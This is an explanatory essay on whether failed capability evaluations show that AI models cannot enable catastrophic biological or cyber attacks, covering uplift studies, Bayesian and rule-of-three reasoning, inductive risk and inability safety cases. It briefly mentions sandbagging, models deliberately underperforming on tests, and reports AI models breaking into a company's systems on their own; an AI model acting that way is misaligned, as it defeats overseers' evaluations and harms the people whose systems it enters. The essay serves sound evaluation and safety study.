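# Do the limits of current AI models show that AI cannot enable catastrophic attacks?

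## The claim that models cannot do it, and the reply that nobody knows

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and scientists have argued over whether these models could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, meaning a deliberate attack that causes mass death or comparable damage. Most of the argument concerns biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Some hold that the models are too weak to make a difference, while others reply that nobody knows what current models or their successors will turn out to be able to do.

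Both positions were stated publicly within eight days in July 2023. On 18 July Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council that AI development was like building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Clark (2023), in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, also warned that people would find uses for a released model that its developers had not anticipated, some of them harmful. The next day Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, went on BBC radio to discuss Llama 2, a model that Meta was giving away free. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, reported that Clegg called the company's released models "quite stupid" in many ways and said that warnings of existential threats mostly concerned models that did not yet exist. On 25 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario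 Amodei, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described six months of work with biosecurity specialists, who had found that the models of the day could fill in some of the harder steps towards a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He said that if the trend continued for two or three years, there was a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all of those steps.

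These statements conflict less than they seem to. Clegg and Amodei agreed that the models of summer 2023 fell short, but disagreed about what to expect next. Clegg was also answering a different worry, about machines that think and reproduce by themselves rather than a chatbot that helps a person build a weapon. Clark and Amodei, though colleagues, gave reasons for concern that are in tension with each other. Clark was concerned because the systems are unpredictable, while Amodei was concerned because progress is predictable and he expected it to lead to a bad outcome.

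Both sides have since become firmer in their views. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that, "at this time", language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quoted that conclusion and reached a similar one from its own review of the published research. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models provide such help. In September 2026 The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* quoted Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit,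 who expected "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio", referring to an Anthropic model whose skill at cyber attacks had caused alarm earlier that year. By contrast, Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes Claus Wilke, who designs viruses and proteins by computer and is "quite confident" that an AI-designed agent capable of killing millions is no cause for worry for another few decades.

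### Three claims in one sentence

People who say "AI can't do that" may mean that a particular model failed particular tests. They may mean that the model cannot help any attacker, whatever tools and effort the attacker brings, which is a much stronger claim. Or they may mean that later models will not be able to help either.

Suppose a garage gives a new apprentice twenty minutes to work out why a car will not start, with no manual or diagnostic equipment, and he fails. With the manual, the equipment and a free weekend, he might well be able to talk the car's owner through the repair. If he could not, the garage's next apprentice might do it in a morning. The test result is valid, but it does not show that this apprentice is no help to anyone or that no future apprentice will be.

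Public statements blur these meanings. Peppin and colleagues are fairly careful, limiting their finding to "current" models and saying that researchers need better methods for studying future ones. But a handful of studies found no statistically significant benefit, and they conclude from this that publicly available models do not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack. This goes beyond the test results towards a claim that current models cannot help. Claims that AI does raise the risk can blur the meanings too. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In it, 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That 70% could include specialists who think today's models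 are harmless but expect later ones to raise the risk.

The claim that future models will also be incapable needs separate support, because tests of existing models cannot directly show it. Clegg pointed to failed forecasts. In November 2023, he recalled predictions from a decade earlier that automation would by then have left no truck drivers (Fortune, 2023). Such failures are a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but not to think that a particular ability will stay out of reach. Wilke's argument is more substantial because it rests on biology. More lethal viruses tend to spread less easily, nobody has done the basic science needed to get round that trade-off, and in his view no model could work out how without long and expensive experiments. If he is right, better test scores alone would change little. But his conclusion applies only to newly designed viruses that kill millions. He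 allows that an AI-designed agent might one day kill hundreds or a couple of thousand people, and his argument does not cover attacks on computer systems.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (War on the Rocks, October 2026), a bioengineering researcher accepts much of Wilke's case but accuses him of fostering complacency. The researcher agrees that AI tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, but argues that they already let moderately skilled people alter existing ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which attack each writer has in mind.

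"Nobody knows" is ambiguous in a similar way. It may mean that nobody has fully measured what an existing model can do, in which case more and better testing would help. It may also mean that nobody knows what a future model will be able to do, and for that we can only rely on forecasts.

### What testers measure

The models at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. Amodei's testimony roughly explains why one generation can differ so much from the last. He estimated a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used for training, the speed of each chip, and the efficiency of the training methods. He said the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply a system's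 power by nearly 6 a year at the low end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and by 20 at the high end (5 × 2 × 2), or by about 32 to 400 over two years.

Those are one executive's figures from 2023, and they describe what goes into a model, not which skills will result. Researchers disagree over whether particular skills arrive gradually or suddenly as the inputs grow. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the same Senate hearing that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT, according to IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*.

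Testers use capability evaluations to measure how well a model performs a task when they make it try. They can seldom set the dangerous task itself. Producing components of a biological weapon to show that a model had helped would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The Hindustan Times article describes a Microsoft team that designed altered DNA sequences on a computer to check whether suppliers' safety screening would catch them. The team made none of the sequences after hearing that others might interpret the work as weapons development.

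Testers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks done in place of the dangerous one. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. A proxy score can overstate or understate how well a model would do the dangerous task, just as a written exam on engines can overstate or understate how well someone repairs them.

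Scores also depend on how hard testers work at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. This often involves a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got and the best they could have got. They do not know its size because they do not know what the best would have been. Amodei acknowledged this problem when he told the senators that it was hard to fully understand what harmful behaviour a system was capable of without releasing it widely to users.

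Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as protein and DNA sequences, and they take some expertise to operate. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. The agents will then run a set of these tools and explain the results in plain language, he expects. A test of a chatbot alone would miss what it can do in combination with such tools.

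Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. The simplest measure is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. If 10 people in 100 managed a task using the internet and 15 in 100 managed it using both the internet and a model, the uplift would be 5 percentage points. A very knowledgeable model can provide no uplift if its users could have found the same material by searching. Peppin and colleagues treat this comparison as the key question, and they fault an early exercise, in which students used chatbots to plan an attack, for leaving it out. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, thinks sceptics underestimate the difference between receiving a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Researchers can test whether that convenience changes what people achieve,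 and the answer may well differ between a novice and a trained biologist.

### From an answer to an attack

Even if a model gives a correct and dangerous answer, an attack is still a long way off. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain that starts with a malicious intention and an idea, moves from biological data to a living agent, and ends with growing, testing and releasing that agent. Information helps mainly in the early stages. The later ones require money, time, materials, a laboratory and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in text. Some estimates they cite put the number of people with the necessary skills and access to materials at about 30,000 worldwide.

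Bad advice is another obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories from people in cold war weapons programmes, told the Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help will not know when its advice is misleading.

People also rarely have both the skill and the motive. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, had the motive and made the chemical, but failed to disperse it effectively. The attack killed 13 or 14 people, depending on the count, while the cult's original plan might have killed hundreds or more.

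Suppose an attack has five stages, and a group that reaches any stage has a 50% chance of completing it. Its chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that guarantees success at one stage doubles that to about 6%. The same help makes no difference if the group has no chance at some other stage, but raises its chance from 50% to 100% if it is already certain to complete the other four. Showing that a model can do one stage therefore doesn't establish that it enables an attack, which also depends on the other stages and on who is attempting them.

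This uncertainty is a reason to avoid hasty reassurance as well as hasty alarm. According to Transformer, most biological evaluations test whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen. Götting says researchers understand the operational side less well. A model that fails the laboratory questions might still help with logistics, which is where Aum Shinrikyo failed.

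Experts disagree about how much protection the physical stages will continue to provide. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models says in El Destape's *¿La IA puede crear armas biológicas?* that the real obstacle is materials, equipment and technical knowledge, which no chatbot can replace. The same article reports a trial in which Jason Kelly of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks put the model GPT-5 in charge of a laboratory, and the human staff refused to hand over the substances it requested. Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replies that an AI system could pay somebody to do the work. Unlike Kelly's staff, a hired technician might not know what they were dealing with.

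Attacks on computers also have stages, from finding a flaw to using it to do damage, but most of those stages take place in software, where a model with a suitable scaffold can act directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own, according to the Irish Times article. One break-in is far from a catastrophe, but the argument that laboratory skills are scarce doesn't apply to attacks on computers, so each kind of attack needs its own assessment.

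Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. The first is reasoning about how much a failed test can prove. Tests of models, and experiments that give people a model and a task, mainly help show whether current models can enable catastrophic attacks. Scaling studies and the record of successive frontier models help show whether future models could. Expert judgement covers both questions, and there is also a record of what people have done with the models in practice.

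## What a failed test can prove: the logic and the arithmetic

If a model fails every task in a capability evaluation, people who think it harmless will count this as evidence, and others will probably reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In a blog post, Cook (2011) objects that this saying confuses evidence with proof. Nobody has seen a dodo in three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence that dodos are extinct, though it is logically possible that one is still alive. The same reasoning sometimes leads to a wrong conclusion. Scientists believed that the coelacanth, a fish known only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

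The difference is how likely people were to come across a survivor. Dodos were large, flightless birds on a single island, whereas coelacanths live in deep water, where hardly anyone was looking. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) approaches the problem by comparing likelihoods, so that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If a model with a dangerous ability is more likely to pass a test than a model without it, it must also be less likely to fail. A failure is then always some evidence, though possibly very weak, for an inability claim, meaning the claim that a given model cannot perform, or help someone perform, a given dangerous task.

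Sober's main example comes from fossils. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate creatures must once have lived, but few animals fossilise and few fossils are found. Failing to find an intermediate is therefore only weak evidence against common ancestry, though finding one would be strong evidence for it. In a more extreme case, a fishing net with wide holes catches no small fish whether or not the lake contains any, so catching none is no evidence that the lake has none. To know which case a failed test resembles, we need to know how often a model with the ability would fail anyway.

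### From a failed test to a probability

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a test result should change the probability someone gives a claim. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability they gave the claim before seeing the result, and adjusts it according to how probable the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 90% of the time and never gives a false positive, so a model without the ability always fails. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and 20 of those would fail. The 800 without it would also fail. Of the 820 failures, 20 would therefore come from models that have the ability, so a model that fails still has a 2.4% chance of having it. If the test detected the ability only half the time, 100 of 900 failures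 would come from models that have it, and the chance would be about 11%.

If p is the prior probability that a model has the ability and d is the test's detection rate, the chance that the model has the ability despite failing is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The table gives this chance for a few values of p and d.

| Detection rate | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
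| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |

Two people can accept the same test result and the same rule and still reach very different conclusions. If a model fails a test that detects the ability half the time, it looks fairly safe to someone who initially saw a 5% chance that it had the ability, and quite worrying to someone who saw a 50% chance. They may also disagree about the detection rate, which is what better testing can do most to settle. If that rate is 10%, a failure should hardly change anyone's estimate.

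Testers rarely know the detection rate. A doctor can try a new blood test on patients known to have the disease and count how many it misses, but testers of a frontier model seldom have a comparable model known to have the dangerous ability. One known reason the rate may be low is the elicitation gap.

The assumption of no false positives matters less here. If one in ten models without the ability passed by luck, the chance that a model that fails the 90% test has the ability would rise only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The chance for a model that passes would change much more, falling from 100% to 69%.

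Repeating a test helps if each repetition is an independent chance to detect the ability. Suppose the prior chance that a model has the ability is 20%, and each independent test detects it half the time. Two failures reduce that chance to about 6%, and ten reduce it to about 0.02%. But suppose the testers have only one method and think it equally likely to be good, detecting the ability 90% of the time, or poor, detecting it 10% of the time. One failure then leaves a chance of about 11%, and ten leave about 4%, over 150 times as much as ten independent tests would. If the model does have the ability after ten failures, the method is almost certainly poor, so the testers would learn very little from an eleventh run and more from a different method.

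### Three hundred failures in a row

So far we have assumed that a model either has an ability or lacks it. In practice, a model may succeed at a task only occasionally, and testers want to know how often. Even if they see no successes, they can put an upper limit on the success rate.

If each attempt has a chance r of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high r could be while still leaving at least a 5% chance of such a run. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%.

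Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced the rule to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication absent from a series can still happen later. They recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients. The approximation is rougher in smaller series. For 10 patients without a complication, the exact bound is 26%, while 3/n gives 30%. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* applies the rule to drug trials. A side effect not seen among 100 patients may still affect up to 3% of later patients, and one not seen among 1,000 may affect up to 0.3%.

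A bound of 1% means that a model with a success rate above 1% would fail 300 times in a row less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model succeeds 1% of the time, since its true rate may be zero. It also doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, since that probability would depend on a prior.

A run of failed tests is less reassuring the more attempts people will make outside the test. Suppose a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts. Three hundred test runs would all fail about 97% of the time, but over 10,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 failures in a row. They could perhaps do that for an automated coding task, but not for a task that needs an expert to grade each answer.

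Rare successes matter most where attempts take little time or money and the attacker can recognise a success. Some attacks on software meet both conditions, because a program can try something, check whether it worked and try again. Both are harder to meet in biology. Someone with 10,000 chatbot answers, one of them correct, still has to find the correct one, and a novice may be unable to. Each laboratory attempt also takes time and materials. A large user base doesn't by itself mean many attempts, because hardly any users want to carry out an attack. If ten people try once each at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.1%.

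The rule of three also applies only to attempts like those tested. A surgeon who has operated on 300 healthy young patients without a death has learned little about the risk of operating on frail, elderly ones. Similarly, 300 failures with one style of prompt and no tools put no limit on the success rate of the same model with a scaffold, or of the model's successor. Attackers will also use whatever approach works best rather than pick one at random from the testers' list.

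Even within a test, 300 attempts may not be independent. Suppose testers run each of 30 questions ten times, and the model either always or never solves a given question. Testers then learn no more from ten runs of a question than from one, so n is 30 and the upper bound is 10%.

Using the upper bound whenever the true rate is unknown can lead to bad decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. If a model has failed 300 times at each stage of a two-stage attack, the upper bound for each stage is about 1%, and multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000. But if every success rate was equally likely before the tests, the expected success rate for each stage is now about a third of 1%, and multiplying those gives about 1 in 91,000. The estimate from the upper bounds is about nine times as high, and for a five-stage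 attack it would be about 250 times as high.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also argues that bounds chosen for caution may backfire in later calculations, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a company has recorded no successes in 30 attempts at one dangerous task and none in 3,000 attempts at another. The upper bounds on the success rates are 10% and 0.1%. If the company divides its safety budget according to these bounds, nearly all the money will go to the task it has tested least, even if all its experts think success at the other is more likely. The paper recommends including existing knowledge in the prior and considering the whole range of uncertainty. This also guards against complacency. If a model has nearly succeeded at a task several times, the company knows more than "zero out of 300", and its estimate should reflect those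 near-successes.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Everything above assumes that the testers reasoned correctly. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines how a very small risk estimate changes once we admit that the argument behind it may contain a mistake. The paper deals with physics, particularly fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth.

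Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates the probability of X given A. The probability that we actually want is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million, but we think there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, which is 11 times the stated risk, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both 1 in 1,000, which raises a stated risk of 1 in a billion to just over 1 in a million, about 1,000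 times higher.

The same applies when a report calls a catastrophe impossible. This sets P(X|A) to zero, and the other half of the formula remains.

How often do serious arguments fail? One estimate that Ord and colleagues cite is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat retraction rates as a lower limit, because many flawed papers never get retracted. High stakes don't guarantee accuracy either. In 1954 American physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would have a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and it produced 15, because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, ran for five years on the strength of a safety report before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its reasoning. (When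 they corrected it, the risk still came out tiny.)

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes of theory, model and calculation, using "model" to mean a scientist's simplified picture of the case. Capability evaluations can go wrong in all three ways. The theory that failing a proxy task rules out success at the dangerous one may be false. The test set-up may poorly represent what a determined attacker would do. A bug in the scoring program may mark correct answers as wrong. Repeating the evaluation would not expose any of these mistakes.

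One objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the collider, and anyone who wants an alarming total can get one by choosing a high value. In the worked example above, a value of 1 in 1,000 makes the total 11 times the stated risk. A value of 1 in 100,000 would make it only 1.09 times the stated risk, and a value of 1 in 10 would make it about 1,000 times the stated risk.

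They reply that people who rely on the stated risk are also guessing, without admitting it. Suppose society would accept the collider only if it caused fewer than 1,000 expected deaths, out of a world population that was then 6.5 billion. The chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. It may be, but somebody needs to give a reason for thinking so. The formula shows what a person must believe in order to take a very low estimate at face value, though it doesn't give the true risk.

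Another objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than stated. This is true of ordinary estimates, but when the stated risk is 1 in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any correction will be upwards. Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can completely disprove that dropping a pencil will end the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. A later section discusses whether a bare possibility of danger should count for anything in the case of AI.

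Courts face this problem when somebody sues to stop an experiment. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge could do little with such a number, because the chance that the physicists have made a mistake somewhere is bound to be vastly greater. The quality of the reasoning therefore matters far more than the result.

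For AI models, the formula is most useful against claims that there is no risk at all, and much less useful against moderate estimates. Someone who puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 10%, and then allows for a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed, will end up between 9.9% and 10.9%, however likely the ability is if the reasoning is flawed. Sceptics who say "probably not" can therefore largely ignore this argument.

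Several independent arguments can together support a very low estimate. The collider's physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that even if both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. There would be danger only if all three arguments were wrong. A case that a model cannot enable a biological attack might similarly combine failed tests of the model, experiments with people and the difficulty of laboratory work. If each argument independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 1,000. But if the tests and the experiments both used weak prompts, the same mistake could undermine both, and they should count as little more than one argument.

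### How sure we need to be

Somebody still has to decide what to do about a model with, say, a 2.4% chance of having a dangerous ability. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone cannot settle when to accept a scientific hypothesis, because no amount of evidence makes it certain. How sure we need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much more confident that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

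Philosophers, following Carl Hempel, call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A developer that wrongly judges a model harmless may release something that helps an attacker. If it wrongly judges the model dangerous, it may withhold a useful product, or make the model refuse questions from people developing vaccines or fixing software. False alarms also use up money and attention that could have gone to real dangers, and after a few of them people may ignore later warnings.

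The standard of evidence for clearing a model depends on how much worse it is to clear one wrongly than to restrict one wrongly. If it is nine times as bad, clearing the model is the better choice only when the chance that it has the ability is below 1 in 10. A model that failed the 90% test still has a 2.4% chance of having the ability, so it can be cleared. One that failed the 50% test has an 11% chance, just above the limit, so it can't. If wrongly clearing a model is 99 times as bad, the limit drops to 1 in 100 and neither model can be cleared. For a catastrophic attack, even 99 may be far too low a ratio, although, as explained earlier, being able to do one stage of an attack falls far short of carrying out the attack.

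In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) shows that such choices arise well before anyone draws a conclusion. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. For a given experiment, a stricter standard of statistical significance reduces false positives, and so needless regulation of industry, but increases false negatives, and so harm to public health. Using more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

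One influential dioxin study tested 50 female rats at each dose and found no significant increase in cancer at the lowest dose. Douglas points out that with so few animals, the study could not have detected an increase of one percentage point, which would matter greatly across a population of millions. Some countries treated results like this as a sign that low doses were safe, and permitted dioxin levels about 100 times as high as those allowed by countries that assumed some risk at every dose. An experiment on AI uplift with a few dozen participants has the same weakness. Several of the experiments that Peppin and colleagues reviewed found "no statistically significant benefit". To interpret such a result, we need to know how large a benefit the experiment could have detected.

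Even reading the results required judgement. Three evaluations of the same rat liver slides produced different tumour counts, and in the third, seven pathologists disagreed so much that they took a majority vote. Counting borderline cases as harmless rather than cancerous makes dioxin look safer. People who grade a model's answers to laboratory questions have to make similar decisions about answers that are nearly right.

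In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey argued that Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The doctor should demand more certainty than the vet, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe may be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability that the vaccine is free of live virus and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

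This is good advice for people who test AI models too, because different people use their results. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it later, but a company that lets anyone download it cannot. The same 2.4% might therefore be acceptable to the first company and too high for the second. If the testers report only that the model "lacks the ability", they have decided for both companies that the figure is acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

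Rudner had anticipated the suggestion. He argued that reporting a probability of 2.4% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 2.4%, so the problem of when to accept a hypothesis returns. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory for assigning such probabilities, and that scientists don't in practice assign them to their laws.

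Douglas's objection is more practical. Before scientists report a probability to decision-makers, they have already chosen a significance level, classified the borderline cases and picked their background assumptions, and the decision-makers may never hear about these choices. The public also tends to treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that the form their advice has to take forces them to make value judgements.

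Jeffrey's recommendation still works despite these objections if testers publish more than a single probability. They can report the number of attempts, how they handled borderline answers, and how often they think their test would have detected the ability if the model had it. A government that fears a catastrophe more than a delay, or a company with the opposite worry, could then apply its own prior and its own judgment of how bad each outcome would be.

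## Tests of models and why they can understate ability

Testers who don't know how often their test would detect an ability can still explain why they find a model's failure reassuring. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers put this kind of explanation in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers keep revising them until the system goes out of service.

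The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if nothing restrained it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* observes that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that lists red lines and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them, but it does not claim that such a case would be sound.

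Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out in full the argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They break that claim into smaller claims until they reach something a test can measure. They also list ways each step could fail.

### From a feared attack to a test score

The template begins with risk models, scenarios that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically minded person with no security training uses an AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity. Developers need to examine only the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks easy for people are also easy for models. But a model might do well at something people find exhausting,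 such as reading huge amounts of code, and still fail at something they find simple.

For attacks that nobody has thought of yet, the template relies on developers to watch how people use the model after release and to withdraw it if something goes wrong. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm might come too quickly for this to work, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with suitable computers can use them to run the model.

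Next, the developer picks proxy tasks for each scenario. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters, so that a computer can mark the answer. The developer also sets a threshold, which requires knowing how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles without the model. In this step, the developer assumes that a model that does badly on the puzzles would also do badly at helping with a real attack. A developer under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that its model is bad at. Scoring the model separately on finding flaws and exploiting them might also miss what it could do by combining the two.

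The developer then chooses whether to have people work through the puzzles with the model's help or to give the model tools and let it work alone. The choice matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent out of the model, and that agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

Finally, the developer reports that the model scored below the threshold, and has to show that the low score didn't come from a mistake in the test or from weak elicitation. How hard testers should try to draw out the model's abilities depends on the attacker in the scenario. To match the most capable attackers, they should give the model tools and a scaffold, train it further on examples, and stop only when they know of no method likely to improve its performance much. Even then, a government might get better results by training the model on a private collection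 of software flaws, which it would have no reason to disclose. The developer should also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, though Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

The conclusion follows only if every step holds. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that giving each one a probability might be more accurate. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of five parts of its argument: the list of scenarios, the proxy tasks, the thresholds, the test settings and the elicitation. If these are independent, the developer should be 0.9⁵, or 59%, confident in the whole argument. With 98% confidence in each part, the figure would be 90%. The remaining 41% or 10% is the chance that the argument has a flaw, not the chance that the model is dangerous.

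The AI Security Institute considers this a good argument for models with low enough capabilities, but says we should be less confident in it as scores approach the threshold. Suppose an apprentice scores 50% on the puzzles. If a model scores 5%, the conclusion would still be right even if testers had missed 40 points of its ability. If it scores 45%, missing 6 points would make the conclusion wrong. We therefore need some idea of how many points testers tend to miss.

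### How far a score can rise

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, found one of the largest known gaps between models' test results and their actual ability. In 2024, Meta published a set of tests called CyberSecEval 2, on which every model did poorly, and concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two members of Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything first.

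Glazunov and Brand gave the same kinds of task to models inside Naptime, a scaffold that imitates how a human researcher works. In up to 16 steps per attempt, a model could look through the code, run its own small programs, watch how the target program behaved and check whether an answer had worked. The table shows average scores on the tests of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A score of 1 means the model solved every task, and the figures for 20 attempts count the best attempt at each task.

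| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta originally reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. With Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 on a single attempt and solved every test within ten. Repetition alone explains little of this gain, since 20 attempts with Meta's prompt produced only partial solutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gained almost nothing, because a model needs a certain level of skill before it can use the tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt explaining its task.

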